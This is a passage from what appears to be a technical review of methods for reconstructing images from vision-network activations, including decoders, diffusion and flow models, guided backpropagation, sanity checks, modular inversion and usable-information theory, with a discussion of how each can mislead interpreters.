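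In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) separated what a layer keeps from what it ignores more explicitly. They first trained an autoencoder to compress an image into a short code and restore it. They then used an *invertible network*, which can run exactly in both directions. It takes the code and the layer's activations and returns variables that follow a standard normal distribution whatever the activations are. These variables describe only what the activations don't determine about the image. To generate a new image, they kept the activations fixed, drew new random values for the variables, ran the network backwards to get a code, and decoded it.

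Rombach and colleagues applied this method to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and sampled 250 images from the activations for each of 100 faces. The variation between images grew roughly exponentially with depth. Head pose could vary in images from the deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that identifies people. Glasses remained visible at every layer, and they concluded that FaceNet represents glasses as part of a person's identity. They then edited attributes such as glasses, hair colour and smile in the images and ran the edited images through FaceNet. Its output was particularly sensitive to glasses and gender, which supports their interpretation of the samples.

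Later work uses *diffusion models*, the technology behind many image generators. A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added to a photograph, so it can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) gave the model the activations at every step, a method they call RCDM. Their rule for interpreting the samples is that the activations encode what the samples have in common but not what varies among them. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same rule to interpret its own network.

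Bordes and colleagues studied networks trained without labels. Many of these learn to give the same output for a photograph and for altered versions of it, such as a cropped or grey copy. Researchers usually apply this training goal to the output of a small extra network, the projector, which they discard after training. Images generated from the activations suggested that the remaining network, the backbone, retains information about the alterations, contrary to a common belief. Images from the backbone kept the pose and size of the animal in the photograph and followed changes in scale and colour, while those from the projector varied much more. Linear probes for the image's class were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the backbone's activations than on the projector's, which fits the idea that the projector discards more.

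They also used RCDM to study how a network's activations changed during training. After one pass through the training data, RCDM turned the activations for a picture of a parrot into images of vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the shapes in the images were better defined.

RCDM uses activations averaged over all positions in the image, whereas *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) kept the positions separate. It took the last grid of activations before averaging, which in ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels, and trained an add-on that uses this grid to steer an existing text-to-image diffusion model. The diffusion model's own weights stayed fixed, and its text prompt specified only "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". Reconstructions from two newer networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, closely matched the original's composition, colours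 and fine detail. Those from ResNet-50 had the right kind of object in the right place but often the wrong colours and textures.

The most recent method starts closer to the answer. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, use *flow matching*, which trains a network to move a starting point z₀ to the code z₁ of a real image along the line

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁, for t from 0 to 1.

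The network learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from the current point and the activations. In many flow models, z₀ is plain noise. Here, another network first predicts the mean and covariance of the codes compatible with the activations, and z₀ is drawn at random from that distribution. The predicted covariance also shows which parts of the picture the activations determine least. This comes close to showing directly what a layer ignores, though Perera and colleagues intended the method for recovering viewable images when a camera sends a server only activations.

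Their model allows a comparison between averaging and sampling because, in theory, taking the whole path in a single step returns the average code, as a squared-error decoder would. On ConvNeXt, the single-step images were closer to the originals in their pixels (21.9 decibels, against 20.8 for the full procedure). But when Perera and colleagues ran the images back through ConvNeXt, the activations of the single-step images were about twice as far from the target (a cosine distance of 0.105, against 0.052).

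The two-pixel example shows how this can happen if the layer outputs the difference |x₁ − x₂| instead of the sum. Both real images then produce 0.8, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), produces 0. The average of several pre-images is often not itself a pre-image, so the network may respond to a blurred reconstruction quite differently than to the original image, even when the reconstruction fairly summarizes what the layer retains.

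### What the decoder adds by itself

A decoder learns from its own training, so a strong one can produce detail that the original network never encoded. In *Fill in the Blanks*, Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to avoid decoders altogether, since it is not straightforward to read a generated image as something the original network learned.

Dosovitskiy and Brox provide the clearest demonstration that a decoder can add details missing from its input. They trained decoders on three older, hand-designed descriptions of images, computed from grey copies of the photographs, so the decoders received no colour information. The reconstructions still had blue skies and green grass, and the colours were often correct. People sometimes came out grey, and some objects got the wrong colour. The three decoders usually agreed on the colours, right or wrong, so agreement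 between decoders doesn't show that the colour was in the input.

They also fed AlexNet's decoders random activations that came from no photograph. Those for the fully connected layers still returned somewhat realistic pictures.

More powerful decoders make it harder to see what the activations have lost. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily, which lowered the network's own accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, and trained their decoder on the result. Its images still looked fairly realistic. Their distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, rose from 4.2 to 10.3, whereas blurry decoders score above 100. But when a separate network outlined the objects in the reconstructions, its score for matching the originals fell from 65.9% to 37.7%, because the decoder had replaced lost content with plausible content. In the same paper, a version of FeatInv scored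 highest on a measure of image quality that doesn't compare images with the originals, but its pixels were far less accurate than the new method's.

What a perfect sampling decoder learns can be written down. For activations a, it draws an image x with probability

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) if f(x) = a, and 0 otherwise,

where p(x) is how common the image is in the training data. The network determines which images are allowed, and the data determine how often each appears. Several checks help to tell these contributions apart, and each catches a different kind of error.

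Running the generated image back through the network tests whether f(x′) is close to a, which decoder training does not guarantee. Bordes and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their activations were to those of each generated image. For four networks trained without labels, the original photograph came first almost every time, with average ranks between 1.00 and 1.16. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65. Bordes and colleagues suggest that such a network gives photographs of the same class very similar activations, so a small error is enough to change the order.

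Nash and colleagues tested their decoder against a harder standard, the most similar image in the training set. On all three datasets, a random sample decoded from the fully connected layer matched the target activations less closely than that training image did. The best of ten samples matched them more closely than the training image on two datasets, but less closely on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Samples from that layer are therefore only a rough guide to what it retains.

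FeatInv's results show why the choice of measure matters:

| Network | Similarity of activations (1 = same direction) | Reconstruction gets the same top label as the original | Image made from the class name alone gets that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

For the last column, Neukirch and colleagues gave the diffusion model only a prompt, such as "a tench, which is a kind of cyprinid", and no activations. The comparison isn't exact, because one column uses the network's own label for the original and the other uses the class in the prompt. Still, a matching label is weak evidence of a faithful reconstruction if a class name alone produces a match almost as often. The similarity of the activations is more informative. That similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18 when the decoder received activations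 averaged over all positions.

Neukirch and colleagues also tested whether other networks recognise the reconstructions. SwinV2 gave the same top label to the original and to the image decoded from ResNet-50's activations in 65% of cases, slightly more often than ResNet-50 itself. They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but the same result would be expected if the diffusion model supplied much of the picture. Metamers, which are found by searching without a prior, usually fail this test, so the prior probably helps make these images recognisable across networks.

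**Comparing samples.** If several samples differ in some property but all produce the target activations when run back through the network, the activations don't determine that property. Checking a single sample this way can't show this. In the original two-pixel example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both return the target activation of 1, so it takes a second sample to show that the choice of bright side was arbitrary.

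The other half of Bordes and colleagues' rule, that a property shared by all the samples is encoded in the layer, is less secure because the decoder can supply such a property itself. If the activations carried no colour information, any grass in the samples would probably still be green, because grass is nearly always green. Every sample from Rombach and colleagues' face model is a face because their autoencoder can produce little else. A shared property is evidence about the layer only if the decoder could easily have varied it.

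Variation can also mislead if the samples don't match the activations. Bordes and colleagues found that RCDM could not reproduce street scenes drawn as flat coloured regions. They then trained a new decoder on pictures of that kind, using the same encoder, and got nearly exact reconstructions. So the encoder had kept the information, but the first decoder could not use it.

**Altering the photograph.** If the grass in the reconstruction is green, one can paint the grass red in the original, compute the activations again and see whether the reconstruction changes. Bordes and colleagues did this when they shifted, enlarged and recoloured photographs before decoding them, which makes their claims about scale and colour stronger than the samples alone would. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the same approach for brightness. One of their hand-designed descriptions should contain no overall brightness,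 yet the decoder recovered it well. When they multiplied the input's pixel values by 10 or by 0.1, the reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder was inferring brightness from the content of the scene. (A later section describes two more tests of this kind: Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured an apple, and Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue in photographs.)

**Decoding an untrained network.** Comparing reconstructions from trained and untrained copies of a network tests the effect of training more than that of the decoder's prior. Suppose a layer with random weights outputs 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂. It gives 0.35 for the two-pixel image (0.9, 0.1) and 0.75 for (0.1, 0.9), so a decoder can recover both images perfectly even though the layer has learned nothing. A good reconstruction from a trained network is therefore evidence that training produced useful features only if an untrained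 copy does worse.

Nash and colleagues estimated the information in a digit classifier, starting before its first weight update. The estimate rose early in training and then fell considerably. A network can lose information as it learns, so a better reconstruction does not imply a better classifier. Bordes and colleagues decoded an untrained ResNet-50 alongside trained ones, but they show only pictures of a dog and of the Earth and do not measure the difference.

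Few papers report all of these checks:

| Work | Ran images back through the studied network | Compared samples | Decoded an untrained network | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and Brox | – | – | – | Grey input, changed brightness and colour, random activations |
| Nash and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for digits | Nearest training images |
| Rombach and colleagues | – | Yes | – | Edited faces run through FaceNet |
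| Bordes and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Pictures only | Altered photographs, second decoder |
| Allakhverdov and colleagues | Other encoders only | – | – | Altered photographs (red and blue swapped) |
| Neukirch and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Class name alone, other networks |
| Perera and colleagues | Yes | Scores averaged over five | – | Compressed activations |

The gap matters most for the encoder rankings. Allakhverdov and colleagues' decoder returns one image, and their scores come from other encoders, so SigLIP2's lead could partly reflect activations that are easier for their decoder to use. As Bordes and colleagues' street scenes suggest, training a second, quite different decoder on each encoder would be a better test than using untrained copies, which would help little because the two encoders share an architecture.

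## Tracing an activation back through the network layer by layer

Tjoa and Guan asked whether anyone could use the intermediate results of image reconstruction. In a pixel search, these are unfinished versions of one image. In a decoder trained end to end, they are activations of a second network, whose units may not correspond to anything in the network being studied. Other methods retrace the studied network's steps in reverse. Each intermediate result has the same shape as the network's activations at that layer, so a researcher can compare the two value by value.

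### Reversing a convolutional network

Zeiler and Fergus did this with a *deconvolutional network*. It needs no training because it reuses the filters of the network under study. To examine one activation:

1. Run a photograph through the network. In every max-pooling window, record which position held the largest value. These records are called *switches*.
2. Set all other activations in the chosen layer to zero.
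3. Unpool by putting each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros in the rest of the window.
4. Rectify by replacing negative values with zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This is the same as multiplying by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each earlier layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus made these pictures for the nine strongest activations of many channels and printed them beside the corresponding image patches. Layer two responded to corners and edges, layer three to textures such as mesh, and layer four to more specific things such as dog faces and birds' legs. For one channel in layer five, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the pictures all showed the grass in the background. In AlexNet, the pictures from the second layer showed artefacts, which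 Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. Their own network, with smaller filters and shorter steps, did not produce these artefacts and classified images better.

They also checked the pictures with forward passes, sliding a grey square across the photograph and recording the channel's total activation. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the picture. But the same experiment showed that the strongest channel need not be the one that matters most for the label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in layer five responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

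These pictures are hard to interpret because the switches, which come from the photograph and bypass the activation under study, can add spatial detail that a single activation could not contain. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) used the same technique on networks with different kinds of pooling. Many of the photograph's edges appeared in the result with max pooling, but there was no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no maximum to locate.

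Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had a network with no pooling layers and therefore no switches. The deconvolutional method still gave clear patterns for the first three layers, but it failed to produce recognisable structure for higher ones. Their explanation is that a higher unit responds to many different images, so no single pattern can represent it. They introduced *guided backpropagation*, which changes only how the signal passes back through a rectifier. The following example compares the rules for three positions:

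| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the rectifier on the forward pass | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Signal arriving from the layer above | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary backpropagation (blocks if the forward value is negative) | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Deconvolutional network (blocks if the signal is negative) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation (blocks if either is negative) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

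Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without switches. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern of active and inactive rectifiers takes the place of the switches. Like the switches, this pattern comes from the photograph, so the method still uses information from the forward pass.

### Why a backward signal is not an inverse

Suppose a layer doubles the first pixel and halves the second. Its weight matrix is diag(2, 0.5), and an image (1, 1) gives the output (2, 0.5). Multiplying this output by the transpose gives

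(2 × 2, 0.5 × 0.5) = (4, 0.25),

whereas the true inverse divides by the weights and returns (1, 1). The two pixels were equally bright in the image, but the backward signal is 16 times as large for the first. It correctly describes the layer's sensitivity, since (4, 0.25) is the gradient of half the sum of the squared outputs. As a reconstruction it is wrong. A square weight matrix has its transpose as its inverse only if it preserves all lengths, as a rotation does.

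Yet guided backpropagation often produces an image that closely resembles the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, starting their analysis with a network with random weights.

When many random filters w are applied to an image patch y, the rectifier passes a signal back only through filters for which w · y is positive. Each of these filters has a part along y and a part at right angles to it. The right-angled parts point in all directions and cancel out on average. The parts along y all point the same way as y, so the average of the active filters does too. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals from later layers, so it adds these filters with positive weights only. The sum resembles the patch, and doing this for every patch approximately recovers the photograph, whichever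 class score the signal started from.

Ordinary backpropagation lets negative signals through, so the contributions cancel and the random network returns noise. The deconvolutional network also returns noise without max pooling. Adding max pooling lets it recover the image, because the pooling switches tend to select positions where the filter matched the patch.

Nie and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. With random weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network reproduced fine details of a photograph of a cat. With trained weights, some of the background disappeared, but the result hardly changed when they started from a different class score. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The ordinary gradient changed considerably, but the pictures from the other two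 methods stayed almost the same.

Training the convolutional layers does change these pictures. As Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into more of those layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the image. Whether the fully connected layers were trained or random made little difference. The pictures therefore show something about which patches pass through the convolutional filters, but very little about how the network chooses between labels.

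### Testing pictures on randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. If a picture explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps from the last layer to the first, making a new picture after each step. The pictures from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Those from the ordinary gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients to make a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer.

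In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained smaller networks to memorise them. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The guided backpropagation pictures changed somewhat, but still highlighted parts of the digits and clothing items that a viewer might find plausible. They compare such pictures to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Its edges can also fall on features that seem relevant to the label, so a viewer who expects an explanation may mistake them for one.

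Later work disputes how much a failed test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that most ImageNet photographs contain one centred object, so even a method that is sensitive to the weights might give pictures of that object for both a trained and an untrained network. They put two images side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso alone. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but highlighted both on a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. For example, integrated gradients, which Adebayo and colleagues also tested, passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the values.

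The espresso result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. Training on pairs favors filtering out baboons early, and guided backpropagation shows what was filtered out. So the failed test does not show that guided backpropagation is always unaffected by training. As with decoders, though, each picture still needs to be compared with one from an untrained copy of the network.

### Learning to invert one stage at a time

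Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, replaced fixed reverse rules with trained ones. They divided each network into stages and trained a separate inverse module for each. If hⱼ is the set of activations after stage j, and h₀ is the image, module Dⱼ learns to minimise

average of ‖hⱼ₋₁ − Dⱼ(hⱼ)‖².

Rathjens and colleagues train each module on real activations, independently of the others. To reconstruct an image from stage three, they apply the modules in sequence, D₁(D₂(D₃(h₃))). The intermediate outputs are estimates of the network's earlier activations.

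The modular method saves computation. For a network with four equally large stages, it trains four decoder stages, whereas end-to-end inversion needs separate decoders of one, two, three and four stages, or ten stages in total. For DETR, a transformer that detects objects and draws boxes around them, the modular method cut the number of trained parameters from 358 million to 96 million. The disadvantage is that errors can build up, because D₂ learned from real activations but receives D₃'s estimates.

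To compare the two approaches, Rathjens and colleagues built end-to-end decoders from the same components. They measured the pixel error of the reconstructions and ran them back through the original networks:

| Network and stage | Mean squared pixel error × 100, modular / end-to-end | Network's score on the reconstructions, modular / end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, decoder | 9.37 / 6.41 | 0.03 / 0.00 (average precision) |
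| ViT, encoder | 0.94 / 0.75 | 60% / 60% (accuracy) |
| Swin, last stage | 2.91 / 1.78 | 46% / 17% (accuracy) |
| DeiT III, encoder | 1.12 / 0.48 | 67% / 67% (accuracy) |

The modular reconstructions had larger pixel errors in every row, but Swin recognised far more of them. Rathjens and colleagues explain that an end-to-end decoder fills gaps with a grey average, while each module has to supply plausible activations for the stage below. This makes the result easier to recognise, but it lets every module add content the network had discarded.

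DETR changed images the most. It passes a photograph through a ResNet-50 backbone, a transformer encoder, a transformer decoder, and then a prediction head that outputs class scores and boxes. When Rathjens and colleagues coloured a stop sign green, the reconstruction from the backbone still showed a green sign. The green faded in the encoder, and the sign was red in the reconstruction from the decoder. A giraffe they had coloured grey was yellow when reconstructed.

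Reconstructions from ViT, the vision transformer described earlier, kept the altered colours and remained detailed throughout. Reconstructions from DeiT III, which has the same architecture but was trained differently and on a smaller dataset, also remained detailed. Those from Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows, kept fine detail until the last two of its four stages, where colours shifted slightly and outlines became distorted.

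The colour reconstructions suggested that DETR should cope better with recoloured photographs than ViT, and a forward test supported this. Recolouring whole images left DETR's detection performance unaffected but reduced ViT's classification accuracy. This is a good example of an intermediate reconstruction leading to a testable prediction, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the two networks did different tasks on different datasets.

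In another experiment, Rathjens and colleagues substituted noise for 20% of the vectors that represent image regions. In ViT's reconstructions, the noise stayed in the corresponding patches, even when the altered vectors had first passed through the whole encoder, whereas DETR's reconstructions filled the gaps with plausible content. The ViT result suggested that its patches exchange little essential information, so the researchers switched off attention between them, leaving only the class token able to collect information from the patches. After further training, this network still reached about 69% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84% for the original network on nearly perfect copies of the photographs.

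They then investigated why DETR and ViT differed. DeiT III's results made ViT's huge training set an unlikely explanation. Retraining DETR to classify images didn't remove the shifts in colour and shape, but removing the later blocks of its convolutional backbone reduced them, which suggests that the backbone is a major cause.

Rathjens and colleagues' claims about what DETR adds to a scene are less convincing. In one reconstruction, a person wearing a tie acquired a suit. In another, which used only boxes and the top class for each detected object, what looked like an extra person appeared beside a horse. They suggest that DETR has learned which objects tend to occur together. But boxes and class names don't specify details such as the cut of a jacket, and the inverse modules, like other decoders, could have supplied these from their own training photographs. Rathjens and colleagues saw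 the same changes when they trained the inverse backbone with other error measures, so squared error is unlikely to be the cause. The changes could still come from associations that the modules, rather than DETR, learned from the same kind of photographs.

The intermediate reconstructions also locate a change less precisely than they seem to. When DETR failed to detect a bicycle, the bicycle faded in the reconstructions from the backbone and encoder and was gone by the decoder. The backbone may have begun to lose the bicycle, but a weak inverse module could cause the same fading. Rathjens and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a property of a reconstruction to one stage usually takes further quantitative tests.

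### Repairing the backward signal

Shu goes back to ordinary backpropagation and tries to turn its signal into an estimate of the earlier activations. The method calls this *source-grounded* inversion, because it uses the network's derivatives at the photograph that produced the activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and select some or all of the activations at one layer.
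2. Send them back by one stage using backpropagation. Call the resulting signal r.
3. Multiply r by a repair matrix G to get a first estimate of the activations at the earlier stage.
4. Send this estimate forward again, using the stage's derivatives at the photograph, and subtract the result from the activations in step 2.
5. Send the difference back and multiply it by a second matrix, D, to get a correction. Add this to the estimate.
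6. Repeat from step 2 for the next earlier stage, using the corrected estimate, until the result is an image.

G is a *Wiener map*, the linear map with the smallest average squared error. Shu calculates it from the signals r and real activations h of about 4,000 calibration images, by minimising

average of ‖G r − h‖² + λ‖G‖².

The second term prevents very large weights in G. For images, Shu fits a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, so G can combine channels but can't mix coarse patterns with fine ones. D has the same form and predicts the error that G leaves.

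In the two-pixel layer, the backward signal was (4, 0.25), so the ideal repair would multiply its values by 0.25 and 4. Suppose the pixels vary independently across the calibration images, with a mean square of 1. With Shu's rule for setting λ, the first matrix gives an estimate of about (0.995, 0.44). The second pixel is too dark because the penalty on large weights has the greatest effect where the layer transmits little. Sending this estimate forward gives (1.99, 0.22) instead of (2, 0.5), and the second matrix corrects for the shortfall, bringing the estimate to about (0.999, 0.997).

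In real networks, the derivatives differ between photographs, so one shared G can't be right for all of them. Shu measured the cosine similarity between the pixels of the final image and those of the photograph. On ResNet18, the unrepaired backward signal scored 0.0002, G alone scored 0.901, and G with the correction scored 0.938. On a vision transformer, the correction raised the similarity from 0.312 to 0.702.

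Like a decoder, the repair matrices can use patterns in the calibration images to fill in discarded detail. When Shu used matrices fitted on a different collection of photographs, average similarity hardly changed for ResNet18 (0.937 to 0.932) but fell from 0.721 to 0.662 for the vision transformer.

When Shu set all the selected activations to zero, the output image was exactly zero, so the method doesn't add a fixed picture regardless of the activations. This result follows from the design, because neither matrix adds a constant. It can't rule out the kind of filling-in just described.

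Shu also combined the activations from one photograph, A, with the network's derivatives at another, B. On ResNet18, the resulting image resembled B, with a similarity of 0.939 to B and only 0.034 to A. Images from the vision transformers also followed the derivatives, but the activations influenced them more than they did on ResNet18.

Shu concludes that the derivatives are part of what defines an inverse, and says that similarity to the photograph does not measure correctness. This is consistent, but it limits what anyone can learn from the images. Combining A's activations with B's derivatives gave an image about as close to B as B's own activations normally would. A clear reconstruction from ResNet18 is therefore poor evidence that the selected activations retain the visible detail, just as switches were a problem in the deconvolutional network. It is more informative to compare images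 made with the same derivatives but different activations. Images from separate channels did differ, with an average similarity of 0.497 on ResNet18 and 0.230 on the vision transformer.

### Interventions on the traced features

To connect features with decisions, Shu used three networks trained to identify bird species. For each of 16 correctly classified photographs per network, Shu ranked the channels at four depths by activation times gradient, which estimates how much each channel supports the predicted label. Shu then replaced the activations of the top 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels with average values and measured how far the network's preference for that label fell. In all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size, replacing the top channels reduced the preference more than replacing random groups of the same size, and every confidence interval excluded zero. The effect was in the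 same direction in every combination when Shu set the channels to zero instead.

The intervention result is good evidence that the selected channels affect the decision. Shu also made inverse images of the same groups, but neither the ranking nor the intervention used them, so they contributed nothing to this evidence. The score of 48 out of 48 is also less surprising than it sounds, because the ranking already estimates the effect that the intervention measures. If the image for an influential group shows a wing, the intervention doesn't establish that the wing activated the group. Someone would have to alter the wing in the photograph and measure the channels again.

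A patch vector can produce an image even when it has no effect on the network's prediction. Shu inverted each of the 49 patch vectors in a vision transformer at several depths. At the second layer, 42% of the image's magnitude lay in the patch's own position. At the deepest layer tested, this fell to 6.5%, with the rest spread across the picture. Shu also set each patch vector to zero inside the network. At an intermediate layer, zeroing the highest-ranked patches reduced the preference for the predicted label more than zeroing random ones. At the deepest layer, zeroing a patch vector had no effect because the classifier reads only the class token there, but every patch vector still produced an image.

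## What reconstructions add to forward measurements

The strongest objection to inversion is that a reconstruction is made from activations the researcher already has, so it can't contain more information about the photograph than those activations do.

The objection rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let Y be a property of the photograph x, such as the colour of a car in it. For any procedure R that receives only the activations,

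I(Y; R(f(x))) ≤ I(Y; f(x)),

where I is mutual information. Processing can lose information about Y but can't add any. The random numbers in a sampling decoder make no difference, because they have nothing to do with the photograph.

The theorem holds even though decoders recovered correct colours from colourless descriptions. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues also often recovered the correct colours of grass and sky from HOG, which divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. Grass has a characteristic pattern of edges, so HOG already carried statistical information about greenness, and the inversion method had learned the connection from other photographs.

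However, the theorem also applies to forward measurements. A probe's output, an activation map and a list of top-activating real images all come from the activations, so none of them can contain more information than the activations do. If this limit made reconstructions worthless, it would make probes worthless too, and researchers would have only the raw activations to study.

### Information that a reader can use

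The reply to the objection is that an explanation depends on what its reader can learn from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise, starting with the example of encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt an encrypted message, so in classical information theory it carries as much information as the plain text, even though almost nobody can use it in practice.

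Their definition starts with a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules that a particular reader can apply. Each rule g takes an observation a and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The reader must also be free to ignore the observation. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation is

H_V(Y | A) = the smallest average of −log g[a](y) that any rule g in V achieves,

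and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for a reader who sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | A).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can increase usable information, as decryption does.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations. The first is +1 if the left half of the image is bright and −1 if it is dark, and the second does the same for the right half. All four combinations are equally common. Let Y be whether the two halves differ, which creates an edge down the middle. The activations determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. But no weighted sum of them separates (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) from (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so a linear probe can do no better than predict a 50% chance of an edge every time. The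 information usable by a linear probe is therefore zero. If a decoder reconstructs the two halves as an image, anyone looking at it can see the edge.

A person could also work this out from two numbers, but not from thousands. A decoder makes the activations readable to a human viewer, much as decryption makes a message readable.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version, the information in one variable that is usable beyond another. This is the quantity that matters here. If W is the set of forward measurements, P is the reconstructed picture and V is the set of predictions a person can make, the picture adds

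H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, P).

The answer depends on the person, on which forward measurements they already have, and on Y.

The useful choices of Y are facts about the network, such as whether a layer responds differently to a red car and a blue one. If Y is the colour of the car, the reconstruction adds nothing, because the researcher can look at the original photograph. Comparing the reconstruction with the original can help answer questions about the network. The answer also isn't limited to the information in a single activation vector, because a trained decoder has learned from thousands of vectors from the same network. But those vectors are still forward measurements, so a researcher with enough skill could have got the answer from them directly.

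Vondrick and colleagues measured how much inversion helps people read features. The usual forward display of HOG is a *glyph*, a diagram with short strokes for the edge directions in each cell. They used 2,000 image windows containing objects from 20 categories, and three people classified each display. People were right 19% of the time with glyphs and 38% with the best inversions, compared with 5% for guessing. Computer vision PhD students at MIT reached only 23% with glyphs.

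Both displays came from the same features, so the difference reflects how well people could use each display. Invented detail can't explain it, because the answers had to match the object in the original photograph. The result also depended on the object. The glyph did better for bicycles (41% against 31%), probably because wheels produce a distinctive circle of strokes. The inversion method with the best pixel score gave only 28% accuracy, so similarity to the original was a poor guide to usefulness.

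Here Y was still a property of the photograph. More relevant to interpretability, the categories people recognised well in the inversions tended to be those a HOG-based detector found reliably (rank correlation 0.77).

### A probe and a decoder on the same question

Suppose the question is whether a layer keeps colour. A linear probe and a decoder seem to be quite different tools for this, but a decoder trained on squared error is a kind of probe. Xu and colleagues show that if the rules in V are bell curves of a fixed width centred on linear predictions, usable information equals the variance that linear regression explains. Replacing the linear predictions with a decoder's gives

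I_V = total variance of the pixels − the decoder's average squared error.

The decoder is a probe for every pixel at once, so nobody has to name a property in advance. But its training also gives no special weight to the property someone cares about. The colour of a small button, for example, hardly affects the total reconstruction error.

| | Linear probe for colour | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Activations and a colour label for each image | Activations and the images themselves |
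| What it returns | An accuracy, which can be compared with chance | A picture showing colour along with everything else |
| How it can miss colour | The layer encodes colour in a form that isn't linear | The colour covers few pixels, or the decoder is too weak |
| How it can wrongly suggest that the layer keeps colour | It infers the colour from the type of object | It fills in the usual colour for the object |

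Decoders also take more computation to train than linear probes. A linear probe that uses 768 activations to pick one of seven colours has about 5,400 weights. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained each decoder for 6 to 24 hours on three high-end processors. But a decoder can reveal something that nobody had thought to label.

For example, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) reported in *Inverting Convolutional Networks with Convolutional Networks*, an early version of their paper on decoders, that reconstructions from AlexNet's highest layers tended to be symmetrical. This suggested that those layers hardly distinguish a photograph from its mirror image, because a squared-error decoder averages the images that a layer doesn't distinguish. A probe for left and right would have detected the same thing, but only if someone had thought to train one. Once the reconstructions have suggested the idea, it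 is easy to test with forward measurements, by mirroring some photographs and comparing the activations.

Colour is already a named property, so a probe has the advantage over a reconstruction. The probe is also easier to control. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, so a probe could not infer colour from shape. Linear probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. After they trained the network to classify shape or texture, the probes decoded colour less accurately but still above chance.

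Someone who had tested only the trained network might have concluded that it had learned to represent colour, when training had actually suppressed colour information. As with decoders, the comparison with an untrained network is essential, and it takes little compute with a probe.

### Readable information and used information

Neither a probe nor a decoder shows that the network uses an image's colour. Suppose a layer has one activation, c, for colour and another, s, for shape, and the network's output is 0 × c + 2 × s. A probe can read the colour perfectly and a decoder can reproduce it correctly, but the output would be the same if c were always zero.

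Real networks also contain information that their decisions barely reflect. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested AlexNet on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The network's labels mostly matched the texture, yet linear probes on its convolutional layers identified the shape more accurately than the texture (77.9% against 65.6%). Probes on the fully connected layers identified shape less accurately, so the network seems to discard much of the shape information before choosing a label.

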